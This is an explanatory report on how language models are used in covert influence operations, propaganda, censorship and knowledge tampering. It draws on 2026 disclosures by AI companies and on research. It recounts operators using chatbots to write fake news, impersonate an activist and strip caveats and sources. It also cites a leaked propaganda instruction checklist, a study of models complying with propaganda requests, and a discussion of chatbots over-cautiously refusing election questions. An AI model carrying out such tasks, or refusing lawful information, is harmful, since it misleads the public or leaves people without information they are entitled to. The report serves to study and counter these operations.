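# How language models are used for political manipulation, censorship, knowledge tampering and propaganda

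## How language models came to matter for political speech

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek run on LLMs, and search engines such as Google and Bing now use them to write short answers above their results. LLMs can write campaign leaflets or hundreds of comments under a news story as well as product descriptions, and people ask chatbots about ballot measures as well as recipes. Governments, parties, companies and individuals therefore have an interest both in what they can get a model to write and in how it answers other people's questions about public affairs.

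### Early forecasts, 2019 to 2023

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a fairly small research laboratory, announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Given an opening sentence, it could write several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI withheld the full model because it feared uses such as fake news articles, impersonation and automated abuse on social media, and instead published a version less than a tenth of the size. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Some researchers welcomed this staged release as a precedent, while others thought it exaggerated the danger and shut out academics who might have worked on defences. Two recent Brown University graduates also undermined it by publishing their own copy of the model in August, three months before OpenAI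 released the original.

In January 2023, about six weeks after ChatGPT launched, Josh Goldstein and colleagues from Georgetown University, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory published a fuller forecast, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*. It dealt with covert influence operations, which are campaigns to sway opinion or politics that hide who is behind them. Goldstein and colleagues expected cheaper writing to bring in more actors, including firms that sell such campaigns. Operators could also try tactics that had required too much labour before, such as holding a separate conversation with each target. The text would improve, especially for people writing in a foreign language. Because a model can word the same claim in many ways, investigators would also lose the copied phrases they often use to trace networks of fake accounts. Goldstein and colleagues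 considered countermeasures at every stage, from building a model to influencing what a reader believes, and expected that no single one would be enough.

Both forecasts were mainly about propagandists using language models to write, and much less about the public asking the models questions directly, a habit that was only weeks old in January 2023.

### How many people ask chatbots about politics

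About half of US adults now use chatbots and 24% use them daily, according to a February 2026 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily*. Estimates of how many use them for politics vary widely. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, put the share at 8%, based on a Pew survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from a Princeton research group, compares that figure with one of 40% from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a poll of 1,000 adults, found that 56% never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so up to 44% do at least occasionally. Wording probably explains much of the gap, since a question about tariffs or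 immigration forms counts as "politics" but not as "the 2026 elections". *Will LLMs Help or Hinder the Democratic Process?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites surveys in which 9% of British respondents had used chatbots for political information and 4.5% for help in deciding how to vote.

Getting news from chatbots is still uncommon, but it is growing. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reported that 15% of US adults did so at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier, though only 1% preferred to get news that way. In the international survey behind the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of respondents used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% in 2025. The share was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest, and it was well above average at both political extremes. A third of these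 users ask chatbots whether a news source is reliable, so a slanted answer can also affect how much they trust other things they read. Across 27 markets, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news and 4% always or often clicked through to the original source. That is fewer than half of the users, and people may well overstate how often they do this.

Far more people see text written by a model without asking for it. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, found that 77% of US adults see these summaries at least sometimes, and 59% see them often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025. Not all of these summaries are about politics, and the Reuters Institute notes that Google turns its summaries off for some breaking news. Still, someone who would never ask a chatbot about a candidate may read a model's account of that candidate after an ordinary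 search.

Conversation logs show what people typed rather than what they remember doing, as surveys do, but they cover only the users of particular products. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, classified 4.30 million publicly available conversations from 2023 to 2025 and found political content in 3.9%. Most of these were practical requests for information, a draft letter or help with an official document, and few users stated an opinion. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives figures for Claude, the company's chatbot, in an ordinary week before the vote. Politics, broadly defined, came up in 5.75% of US conversations and elections or voting in 0.51%, while about one in ten thousand asked for advice on whom or what to vote for. On Election Day the election share rose roughly tenfold, to more than 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back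 on the 2026 midterms* (2026). People were much more likely to want help with the decision itself in judicial races and ballot measures. Most voters know little about these contests and have few other sources of information, so if slanted answers can change votes, they are probably most likely to do so there.

### Where an answer can be shaped

Just before the midterms, the Algorithms+Elections Project had people ask ChatGPT how the tariffs had affected the country. Several parties help shape the reply to such a question. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the content creators who publish text, the developers who train a model on it, the providers who offer the model to the public, and the end users. One company is often both developer and provider, but a provider can also buy a model that somebody else built.

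A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. If most of that text blames tariffs for high prices, the model becomes more likely to write sentences that do the same. In post-training, the developer adds examples of good answers and ratings of competing ones, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the preferred kind of answer more probable. This largely determines whether the chatbot takes a position on tariffs, presents two sides or declines to answer.

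The remaining stages happen when a user sends a message. The software places a system prompt ahead of the message. This is a set of standing instructions, normally hidden from the user, and a single line in it about trade policy can be enough to change the reply. In the retrieval step, the chatbot searches the web or a database, adds the documents it finds to the prompt and bases its answer on them. Many products also have an output filter, a separate program that checks the draft and can block or replace it.

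| Stage | Who controls it | Who else can reach it | How soon a change shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Developer | Anyone who publishes on the open web | With the next model, often months later |
| Post-training | Developer | Anyone with the skill, if the parameters are open to download | Days to weeks |
| System prompt | Developer or provider | Staff with access; to some extent users, who can add instructions of their own | Minutes |
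| Retrieval | Provider, who picks the search tool | Anyone whose pages the search tool ranks highly | As soon as the search tool lists the page |
| Output filter | Provider | Governments with power over the provider | Minutes |

A government with power over a developer or provider can press for changes at any of these stages. *Information manipulation in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Bentzen, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, also describes such systems as open to manipulation throughout their life cycle, and adds that false claims can enter through the user's own prompt.

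Consumer chatbots also have memory, which carries details from a user's earlier conversations into new ones. The Algorithms+Elections Project tested its effect with 160 ChatGPT users in five states. Each account sent the same questions twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two models from different companies then rated the slant of every answer on a seven-point scale, with the memory setting hidden. In a preliminary analysis, memory moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, which is a small effect. The slant was in what the answers emphasised, and only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote contained an open endorsement.

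These layers complicate any claim about what a model "believes". Most audits query the bare model through a programming interface, which leaves out the memory and many of the instructions and tools that ordinary users get. Comparing the bare model with the app can help locate the cause of a refusal. If a chatbot refuses a question in the company's app, but the same open-weight model answers it on a private computer, the cause lies in the provider's prompt, search tool or filter. If the model refuses in both places, training is the likelier source.

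### A model as a tool, and a model with bent answers

Someone who alters these stages for political ends slants the model's own answers. The forecasts of 2019 and 2023 mostly concerned a different misuse, in which the model works as its developer intended and someone uses it to write posts, argue with voters, or search comments for critics of a government.

Using a model to write propaganda leaves different evidence from manipulating a model's answers. A propagandist who writes posts with ChatGPT leaves traces in OpenAI's account logs and on the platform that carries the posts, but readers may not know that a model was involved. Users of a manipulated chatbot know that a machine is answering them but cannot see the instruction or planted page behind the answer. Investigators usually have to infer it by asking the same question many times under varied conditions. *Large Language Models in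 Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes models as attackers from models as victims, although its victims are chiefly automated fact-checking systems. One campaign can involve both if an operator has a model write thousands of web pages and publishes them for other models to retrieve.

### Propaganda, persuasion, manipulation and censorship

Propaganda is a deliberate, systematic attempt to shape an audience's beliefs or behaviour to serve the sender's interests. Under this definition, which is close to the one in Garth Jowett and Victoria O'Donnell's textbook *Propaganda and Persuasion*, propaganda need not be false or secret. Persuasion is the broader attempt to change someone's mind with reasons or appeals that the person can recognise as such and reject.

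Suppose a political party puts a chatbot on its website, under its own name, to argue for its candidate with accurate facts. The chatbot counts as propaganda because it is systematic and serves the sender, but it persuades in much the same way as a canvasser on the doorstep. Calling it propaganda therefore does not settle much about whether it is wrong. That depends chiefly on whether its claims are true and whether users know who is talking to them. If the party presented the same program as a neutral voter guide, it would mislead users about who is talking to them.

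Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement by deceiving them, exploiting a weakness or hiding the attempt to influence them. Philosophers dispute whether concealment is essential, and statutes define manipulation more narrowly. Tailoring is hard to classify. Canvassers choose their arguments to suit the voter, and few people object. A chatbot with memory can do something similar based on a conversation about the user's job, and the user has no practical way to notice. But the drift that the Princeton group measured need not reflect anyone's decision to slant an answer. Bentzen points out that generative AI has no intent to deceive, although people can use it to deceive. It seems best to call unplanned drift "bias" and to keep "manipulation" for cases in which a person or organisation chose the slant, or knew of it and kept it for the advantage it brought.

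Censorship is the suppression of speech or information, because of its content, by someone with power over the channel. A chatbot's censorship can be hard, when it refuses to answer, or soft, when its answer leaves out or plays down relevant facts. Refusals for safety reasons look the same to the user, but they withhold help with an act, such as building a bomb, whatever the politics of the person asking. A chatbot that refuses to discuss a massacre is instead withholding knowledge of an event that some government would like people to forget. A practical test is to swap the party, leader or country in the question and see whether the chatbot still refuses.

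The test does not settle every case. A provider's chatbot might refuse all questions about candidates in the weeks before a vote, for fear of getting them wrong. This treats all sides alike but withholds lawful information when people most want it. The fear has some basis. CSIS cites research by Forum AI that found a material flaw in 90% of the cases it tested on the 2026 midterms, although "flaw" covered partisan lean and citations of foreign state-controlled outlets as well as factual errors. Such a refusal is more over-caution than censorship, at least as long as the provider makes the rule public and no government has demanded it.

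### Documented, demonstrated and plausible uses

The evidence for claims in this field varies widely in strength, so it helps to grade them. A use is documented when somebody has carried it out and left a record, such as a company's report on accounts it closed, a leaked contract or a court file. The record proves an attempt but is often little help in judging whether anybody changed their mind. Documented cases also overrepresent careless actors and places where somebody was looking. Anthropic could report that about 0.002% of conversations in its sample broke its election rules because it can analyse what people type into Claude. Nobody can produce the equivalent number for an open-weight model on a private machine.

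In a laboratory demonstration, researchers show that a method works under conditions they control. Much of the catalogue compiled by Wei and colleagues consists of such demonstrations. In some, researchers plant false documents in the collection a fact-checking system searches, so that it returns the attacker's verdict. Experiments can measure an effect, which is rarely possible with documented cases. But the experimenters may know which system they are attacking, and volunteers in a persuasion study may read more attentively than people scrolling on a phone.

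A use is classed as plausible if models are capable of it but no one has shown it happening. For example, a provider might mine its users' stored conversations to choose a different political argument for each of them before an election. This would be classed as plausible until there was evidence of it. The classification can change as evidence appears. When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, fake posts written by a language model were mostly just plausible. Experiments with human readers followed, and companies have since documented covert operations that use models in this way. This evidence establishes that people do it, but how many readers the posts reach and whether they change what those readers think must be measured separately.

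## Running a covert influence operation with a language model

The people running a covert influence operation have to choose an audience and a message, invent personas who will appear to believe it, write in their voices, hide who is paying, publish the result, and report back to a superior or client. Most of the evidence on how they use language models for this work comes from the model companies, because they can read the operators' prompts. The fullest account is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, which covers nine influence operations that used Claude. OpenAI published two shorter accounts of the use of ChatGPT, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) in June and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) in August.

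OpenAI reported the last two cases in the table, and Anthropic reported the rest. The companies choose which cases to publish, and outsiders cannot check the logs. Anthropic presents its cases as the most notable and novel it has found, so they are a poor guide to what is typical. But some cases have outside support. The Central African case began with a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner, which independently confirmed who was involved.

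| Operation | Who ran it | Whose interests it served |
|---|---|---|
| About 70 fake news sites | LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France | Paying clients, none of them identified |
| Election platform for Malaysia | BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul | The sitting prime minister, at least in part; no confirmed client |
| Four newsdesks | Individuals producing copy for Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT | The Russian state |
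| Three propaganda offices | Iranian state-aligned institutions | The Iranian state |
| Radio campaign in the Central African Republic | A Russian-speaking media coordinator in Bangui | The Russian state and the local government |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | One operator | Officials of the United Arab Emirates (link made with high confidence) |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | One person in Gaibandha District | The Awami League, with no proof that the party directed or paid for it |
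| Batches of tweets in Kenya | One operator who also did marketing | Plausibly the ruling coalition |
| Persian-language accounts and broadcasts | A group including at least four staff of exile media | The People's Mojahedin (MEK), an Iranian opposition group |
| The "International Burke Institute" | Operators very likely in Russia | Russia; no agency identified |
| Comments on US data centres | Probably a private Chinese technology company | Provincial governments in China |

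### Commissioning and planning

Several of these operators were businesses. Influence-as-a-service, the sale of covert influence operations to paying clients, lets a politician or government buy a campaign without building one, and deny involvement afterwards. The seller does not need to share the client's views. LKM's sites took different political sides in different countries, so Anthropic infers that the agency was working for whoever paid. The inference is reasonable, but Anthropic found no contract or named customer. The Istanbul company advertised a "real-time political operations ecosystem" in its documents and pursued a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

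Operators used models for a lot of office work at this stage. The Iranian institutions had Claude draft operating manuals, systems of personas and timetables for amplifying posts. One of them, the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, used it to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral and to prepare a nine-part portfolio of influence work abroad. The coordinator in Bangui used a model to write employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, then to score employees' articles against a rubric, and asked it which staff to dismiss. The builders of the Malaysian platform used Claude to write software that combined census data with millions of voter records, so that they could aim messages about race, religion and royalty at each of the country's 222 constituencies.

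Operators had generally settled their political line before they started using the model. The Emirati operation kept its aim, to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide, in a file that the software loaded into hundreds of sessions. The Kenyan operator arrived with topics, talking points and hashtags. Planning documents don't always describe a working operation, because officials everywhere write ambitious plans and a model makes them easier to write. The Iranian plans covered 20 languages, but Anthropic saw the planners working in six.

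Operators often exploit existing disputes. The accounts in OpenAI's June report asked for comic strips about electricity prices, based on genuine reporting by a regional American newspaper, and blamed data centres for the cost to households. In August the social network X said that about 200 suspected Chinese accounts had posted on the subject, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). In a University of Pennsylvania survey that month, 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area. A few hundred accounts cannot explain such widespread opposition, and both OpenAI and X's owner, Elon Musk, have a commercial interest in making it look foreign.

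### Personas and fake outlets

LKM gave each of its sites an X account and a set of invented journalists. At least 250 other accounts, many with AI-generated portraits, commented on the articles and spread them. People still had to register the domains, which they did within ten weeks in mid-2025. They put all the sites on shared infrastructure, which saved effort but later allowed Anthropic to tie the whole network to one operator. The Malaysian platform managed about a thousand fake accounts. Claude again contributed mainly software, for running the accounts and a fake news outlet called Malaysia Pulse.

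The Chinese operators posed as immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers, clerks and investors. In these roles they messaged a YouTuber, a former Chinese police officer now in the US, and encouraged him to talk about the failures of American policy. OpenAI says the tactic appears to be new. If it had worked, the YouTuber would have made the operators' argument to his own audience.

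The MEK-aligned group went further by imitating a real activist. It had Claude read roughly 8,400 of his Telegram posts to learn his style, then used the model to hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise that a machine was involved. Goldstein and colleagues forecast such one-to-one conversations in 2023.

An influence operation can use the names of real people instead of inventing personas with a model. The Burke Institute, which described itself as an "expert community" based in Israel, listed well-known scholars such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky as its experts. In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Brandt found that the list included at least three current and former experts from her own organisation, the Council on Foreign Relations, none of whom had heard of the institute.

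### Writing and translating

Models save the most labour in writing. LKM asked Claude for articles in JSON, a structured format that a website's software can read, with an exact length and three or four links to other pages on the same site. The links were meant to raise the sites' search rankings. Some articles were new, and others were rewrites of real journalism. Claude might turn one source story into opposite political versions for two audiences, or add a political angle to a story that had none.

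The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, or roughly 127 per site. Only 318 of them, under 4%, were about the Democratic Republic of Congo, although Anthropic considers the conflict between Congo and Rwanda the topic most likely to have interested a client. Most of the rest may have served other clients or made the sites look like working newsrooms.

The figures from Bangladesh can be worked through more exactly. The operator's program called Claude in fixed batches, each of which produced 15 headlines, 3 full stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. Anthropic puts the total at a minimum of 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts:

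- 1,500 headlines ÷ 15 per batch = 100 batches
- 300 stories ÷ 3 per batch = 100 batches
- 1,500 image prompts ÷ 15 per batch = 100 batches

Anthropic may have calculated the totals from the number of batches, since the figures fit together so neatly. The operator's 29 accounts averaged between three and four batches each. A person writing three stories a day would need 100 working days to produce the stories alone. The operator chose the targets and the tone, asking for simple stories "so even village people understand". Claude does not make pictures, so the image prompts probably went to another company's model. Other software turned the text into audio and video for livestreams aimed at Awami League supporters with limited literacy.

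The Russian newsdesks used Claude more like an ordinary sub-editor. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used it to turn Romanian and Moldovan news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. A contractor took material from Telegram channels and had Claude write it up in Latin American Spanish. An employee of a state-owned outlet used it to generate captions, tickers and voiceover scripts from newswires and statements by Russia's foreign intelligence service and defence ministry, and at least one piece aired. Editors and presenters ran these desks before Claude and still made the final decisions. Anthropic cannot tell what share of the outlets' output involved Claude.

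A model can also remove mistakes that would reveal a foreign writer. The Burke Institute's operators wrote to ChatGPT in Russian, asked mostly for English and told it to hide any trace of Russian. The articles on the institute's website did not come from ChatGPT, and one of them called Germany's former government "the Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for traffic light. Germans call it the traffic-light coalition, but no German or English speaker would use the Russian word. OpenAI concluded that somebody had put a Slavic-language draft through a translation program.

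### Removing the source's identity

Readers discount a claim when they know it came from a government with a stake in it, so operators try to hide the source. The simplest method is to remove the credit. Malaysia Pulse republished articles from China's Xinhua and Russia's Sputnik under invented bylines, as if they were Malaysian reporting. A slower method is to pass a claim through a chain of outlets. The former Sputnik Moldova editor's stories reappeared on several Russian and Moldovan sites, so that one source looked like several independent ones. In one of the Russian media operations, Claude marked claims as unverified, and the operator told it to drop the caveats and present everything as fact.

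The Iranian institutions preferred to rely on other people's authority. During the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, one operation attributed false claims to Western research institutes, including Brookings and RAND. An operator at the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization wrote that the job of its cultural attachés was "not to be the narrator, but the director". The exiled MEK hid its identity in a similar way. It avoided naming itself in its first Instagram posts, and in most of its Persian output it replaced the protest slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom" with its own version, "Woman, Resistance, Freedom".

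In the Emirati case, the operator borrowed the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation and had Claude write complete testimonies for two named people to deliver at the 62nd session of the UN Human Rights Council. The operator's instructions ensured that neither speech mentioned the United Arab Emirates, which Anthropic describes as a party to the war in Sudan. To diplomats, the speakers would have sounded like independent local witnesses. Anthropic refers in its summary of trends to ghost-written testimony "delivered" in a live session, but says in its detailed account that it cannot confirm that any of the testimony reached its audience.

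One operation posed as a research organisation called the Burke Institute. Alongside respectable scholarship, its website published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia and disparaged Western countries. OpenAI examined a sample of 36 articles credited to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, several with the wrong author. A paper on migration, for example, carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. ChatGPT had a much smaller role. The operators used it to produce promotional posts, replies to Substack users, German-language posts for a Telegram channel, logos for a dozen channels, and summaries in Russian.

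OpenAI's evidence does not support the opening claim in Brandt's article that the operators used ChatGPT "to build" the institute, though they may have used other models. Brandt also reports that Meta, which found related activity on Facebook and Instagram, traced attempts to post fabricated papers by fictitious authors on real academic hosting sites. The institute has published a heated, unsigned statement disputing press coverage, but it did not address UNICEF's denial that the two are partners. OpenAI does not determine how the operators in Russia relate to a handful of real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences.

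### Posting and reporting to superiors

Models helped less with distribution, where they mainly prepared material and wrote code. The Kenyan operator received tweets in sets of exactly 50, sometimes with a button that copied them all. In Bangladesh, a script queued videos on YouTube weeks ahead. Software probably also posted LKM's nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda, which appeared on its sites within three minutes of each other on 11 September 2025.

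Getting into an established channel still took money or connections. The coordinator in Bangui had a radio station, Radio Lengo Songo, founded by the Russian mercenary company Wagner in 2017. The coordinator also got airtime on the national broadcaster in exchange for places on a Russian training programme for journalists. One of the Iranian operations paid for promotion on more than 100 domestic channels.

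Operators also used language models for paperwork. The Chinese contractor's staff asked ChatGPT to draft and polish reports on their own performance, which set out aims such as building credible accounts and attractive images. They used it for clerical jobs too, such as extracting usernames and formatting data for spreadsheets. A second group of Chinese accounts, whose prompts resembled police work, had it edit their reports. In the Burke Institute case, one operator repeatedly asked for Russian summaries of the Telegram channels' activity, presumably for someone who did not read the channels in their original language.

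The people who write these reports have a reason to exaggerate. The Malaysian platform had a dashboard that showed the likes and views its fake accounts had generated for each politician, and a setting for how many artificial views each should receive. One request was for a million views for the prime minister's account. A client would see on the dashboard a large number that the seller had manufactured. Anthropic could not verify any of the figures.

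### Marketers and companies at home

The Kenyan operator used the same template for retail brands as for politics, with a link in every fifth post. Kenyan agencies commonly pay local influencers to push messages that look spontaneous, according to Anthropic, so a political campaign can buy the same service as a retail brand.

An American case involves public relations rather than tweets. *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, an April 2026 article by Tyler Johnston, examined The Wire by Acutus, a news site with no named editors or reporters. Johnston leads the Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of the AI industry. He began with an email from a "Michael Chen", who wanted a written interview with Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, about an AI bill in Tennessee. Johnston could not find a reporter by that name.

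He did find much of the editorial system, because the site sent its code to every visitor's browser. The system included a form for giving the model background and suggested questions, a button that generated a draft, and references to an "AI interviewer". "Chen" was probably that interviewer, and at least one real expert, a Harvard professor, seems to have given it quotes in good faith. An AI-text detector rated 69% of the site's 94 articles as entirely machine-written and 28% as partly so. Detectors can be wrong, but the site's database also suggested that AI had written the text, because it had a field that stored the AI's original wording.

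The database also shows how little work people did. An automated review flagged problems in each draft, and somebody, presumably a person, marked them as resolved. The median time from the first resolution to the last was 44 seconds, and publication typically followed 10 seconds later. The automated reviewer still rated 42 of the 94 articles as needing revision when they were published.

Who paid for this is disputed. Johnston links the site to Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public relations firm, because the firm's president shared Acutus articles and appeared in them, and many of the articles suited the firm's clients. One of those clients is the consultancy Targeted Victory, whose chief executive co-founded Leading the Future, a political fund financed largely by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Johnston argues from this that the fund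 "appears" to be behind the site. The links are suggestive, but they only show that these groups are associated, not who paid for the site.

Leading the Future replied, in a statement quoted by the newsletter Obsolete, that it had not known of the platform, that a third-party vendor seemed to have used it, and that the fund had ended the vendor's engagement. OpenAI says that it has neither funded nor directed Leading the Future, and that Brockman gave his money in a personal capacity. But Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Nathan Leamer, who runs the fund's sister organisation, Build American AI, told the outlet in a text message that OpenAI was one of his four funders. The fund and OpenAI both dispute this. Build American AI has separately admitted that an outside vendor ran several anonymous accounts on X. As of August, Acutus had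 published nothing since its exposure, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026).

### Reconstructing a pipeline from its output

Johnston was lucky to have the code. Researchers usually have only the published text, but careless operators leave traces there too. For *Propaganda Forensics* (2026), Icard, Vuichard and colleagues collected 2,646 French articles from 84 websites belonging to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation that often imitates real news outlets. They compared these with 2,385 articles on similar subjects by journalists at the French press group SIPA Ouest-France.

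Icard and colleagues first used a language model to search for leaked instructions, meaning remarks to the operator that nobody deleted before publication. The search flagged 238 articles, about 9% of the total, with at least one on 50 of the 84 sites. Of these, 115 contained text about the writing task itself, such as a note that the source article did not mention President Macron. Another 81 contained a role the operator had assigned to the model, such as an expert with 30 years of experience, and 42 had stray English. They did not check the search against human judgements, so these numbers are approximate.

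One article contained a full checklist of the model's compliance with ten instructions. The model had to extract an existing article, rewrite it in French, change the wording but keep the substance, and mention no other media. It also had to condemn Macron, Ukraine's President Zelensky and the Ukrainian military leadership, dwell on France's economic problems, speak well of Putin, and add nobody the source did not mention. The last instruction conflicts with the order to condemn these people if the source does not mention them.

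Much of the collection shows the effects that similar instructions throughout would produce. Quotations made up 11% of sentences in an average Storm-1516 article and 32% in the comparison articles, as one would expect from a model told to leave out other media. The propaganda was also more subjective, and more negative, especially towards the end of an article. One article on thefts of expensive bicycles concluded that Macron's government had ignored the problem and so worsened the economic crisis. The leaked checklist makes the instructions a likely cause of these differences. But mainstream newspapers and propaganda sites differ in many ways besides the use of a model, so it is unclear how much the instructions contributed.

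Repeated text was another clue. Excluding exact duplicates, nearly 10% of the Storm-1516 articles shared more than half their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5% of the SIPA articles. The operation produced many copied phrases, presumably because it kept reworking the same material, whereas the 2023 forecast was that models would deprive investigators of such phrases.

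Icard and colleagues then tried to identify the model, using the tendency of language models to change machine-written text less than human text when asked to rewrite it. They measured this with a similarity score:

similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer text)

The edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. If a 1,000-character article needs 300 changes to match a rewrite of the same length, the score is 0.7. Security researchers at Insikt Group had previously attributed the articles to versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3, run on the operators' own machines. All three suspected versions altered the propaganda less than the newspaper articles. But so did two models from the Mistral family, which nobody had suspected, and Mistral's own model showed the largest gap. A Qwen model showed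 no significant difference, and a Gemma model altered the propaganda more than the newspaper articles. The result is therefore consistent with Llama 3 but does not rule out Mistral. Because the test only compares a short list of candidates, it cannot show that the model the operators used is among them.

### The rhetoric of model-written propaganda

In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) extracted a thesis from each of 1,000 news articles and asked language models to argue it in an article with "propaganda-style messaging". Two sets of classifiers, trained on articles that people had labelled, then judged whether each result was propaganda and counted the rhetorical techniques in it. GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3 produced propaganda 99% of the time, and Llama 3.1 did so 77% of the time. GPT-4, o1, o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the request. All of these models are now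 old, so the refusals are weak evidence of how current ones would respond.

All three compliant models used more loaded language (emotionally charged wording) and more exaggeration or minimisation than human propagandists. They also used more flag-waving (appeals to national or group feeling), with GPT-4o using it three times as often as people did. GPT-4o appealed to fear four times as often as the human writers, and Mistral twice as often. Llama used about a third as much name-calling as the human writers and Mistral about half as much, while GPT-4o was close to the human level. Name-calling may have been less common because developers had trained the models to avoid abuse.

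The classifiers are imperfect, since they also labelled as propaganda 14.4% of the articles that Llama wrote when asked for neutral text, and 24.5% of Mistral's. A bigger problem is that a model asked for "propaganda" may write a caricature of it, whereas the operators in Bangui and Nairobi wanted text that sounded like a local journalist or an ordinary citizen. Software that looks for overt rhetoric would probably miss much of that text. The Storm-1516 articles passed for news but were measurably more negative and opinionated than the press, which suggests that real operations fall somewhere between these two styles.

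Jose and colleagues also tried to train Llama 3.1 to write less propaganda. They made pairs of articles on the same thesis, one neutral and one propagandistic, and trained the model to make the neutral version more probable and the other less. With the best of three methods, the share of outputs classed as propaganda fell from 77% to 10%, and the average number of techniques per article fell from 24.1 to 1.8. This training could help a company that runs the model on its own computers. It would do little against operators like those behind Storm-1516 if Insikt Group is right about them, because two of the three Llama versions it suspects they used are copies that somebody had already retrained not to refuse requests.

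## How far AI-assisted operations reach

OpenAI and Anthropic rate most of the operations they expose on the Breakout Scale, which the investigator Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020, before he joined OpenAI. The scale has six categories, and an operation moves up them as its content spreads beyond the accounts that first posted it.

| Category | How far the content spreads | Operations in the companies' 2026 reports |
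|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Tweets in Kenya; comments on US data centres; "Tech and Tariffs", another campaign linked to China |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | LKM's fake news sites; the Malaysian election platform; the MEK-aligned group; comments by "Bogus Bylines" |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The Iranian propaganda offices; fake news in Bangladesh; the Emirati campaign; the Burke Institute (low end); "Fish Food" (top end) |
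| Four | Mainstream media | The Central African radio campaign; "Trolling Stone" and "No Bell" (both low end); articles by "Bogus Bylines" |
| Five | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people amplify it | "Dark Clark" |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, such as violence | None |

Anthropic gave no rating to the Russian newsdesks, whose outlets already had audiences. Ratings have risen over time. None of the first five operations OpenAI exposed, in 2024, scored above Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. But the rise may only reflect which cases the companies chose.

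### Ratings and audiences

Most of the operations found few real readers. Anthropic saw little or no authentic engagement with most of the content in its cases, and it closed several operations before they could build an audience. OpenAI found no meaningful breakout in either of the China-linked campaigns it reported in June, and PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* described the effect of the data-centre campaign as "basically nothing". Most of the Burke Institute's posts also got few views, but its Telegram channels had around 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*.

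OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) reports very small audiences for some operations. A Chinese campaign in late 2025 against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, posted YouTube videos that had at most four views each a month later. Its most-viewed meme on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. Another operation, "Trolling Stone", defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, and its accounts commented on its own articles to make them look popular.

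"Trolling Stone" still reached Category Four, because regional news sites in Argentina published some of its articles. So did "No Bell", an operation probably run from Russia. It wrote for African audiences, praising Russia and criticising Ukraine, Britain and the United States. Many of its articles appeared on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with his byline but no credible evidence that he exists. The photograph published with some of them also appears on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

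The scale therefore records the kind of channel an operation reached, which is a poor guide to how many people it reached. The largest "No Bell" Facebook page had about 3,000 followers, while a single tweet from "Fish Food", one category lower, had more than 150,000 views. The companies also have to judge borderline cases. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, although it found no evidence of an audience beyond those accounts. It put the MEK-aligned group, which had television and radio as well as social media, in Category Two because the content stayed within the group's own outlets and accounts.

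A rating can also depend on evidence that later looks weak. OpenAI rated "Stop News", a Russian operation, Category Three in October 2024, largely because of apparent "information partnerships". By August 2025, the main X account of its African outlet had 172 followers and no post with more than four retweets.

### The same batch of posts, with very different results

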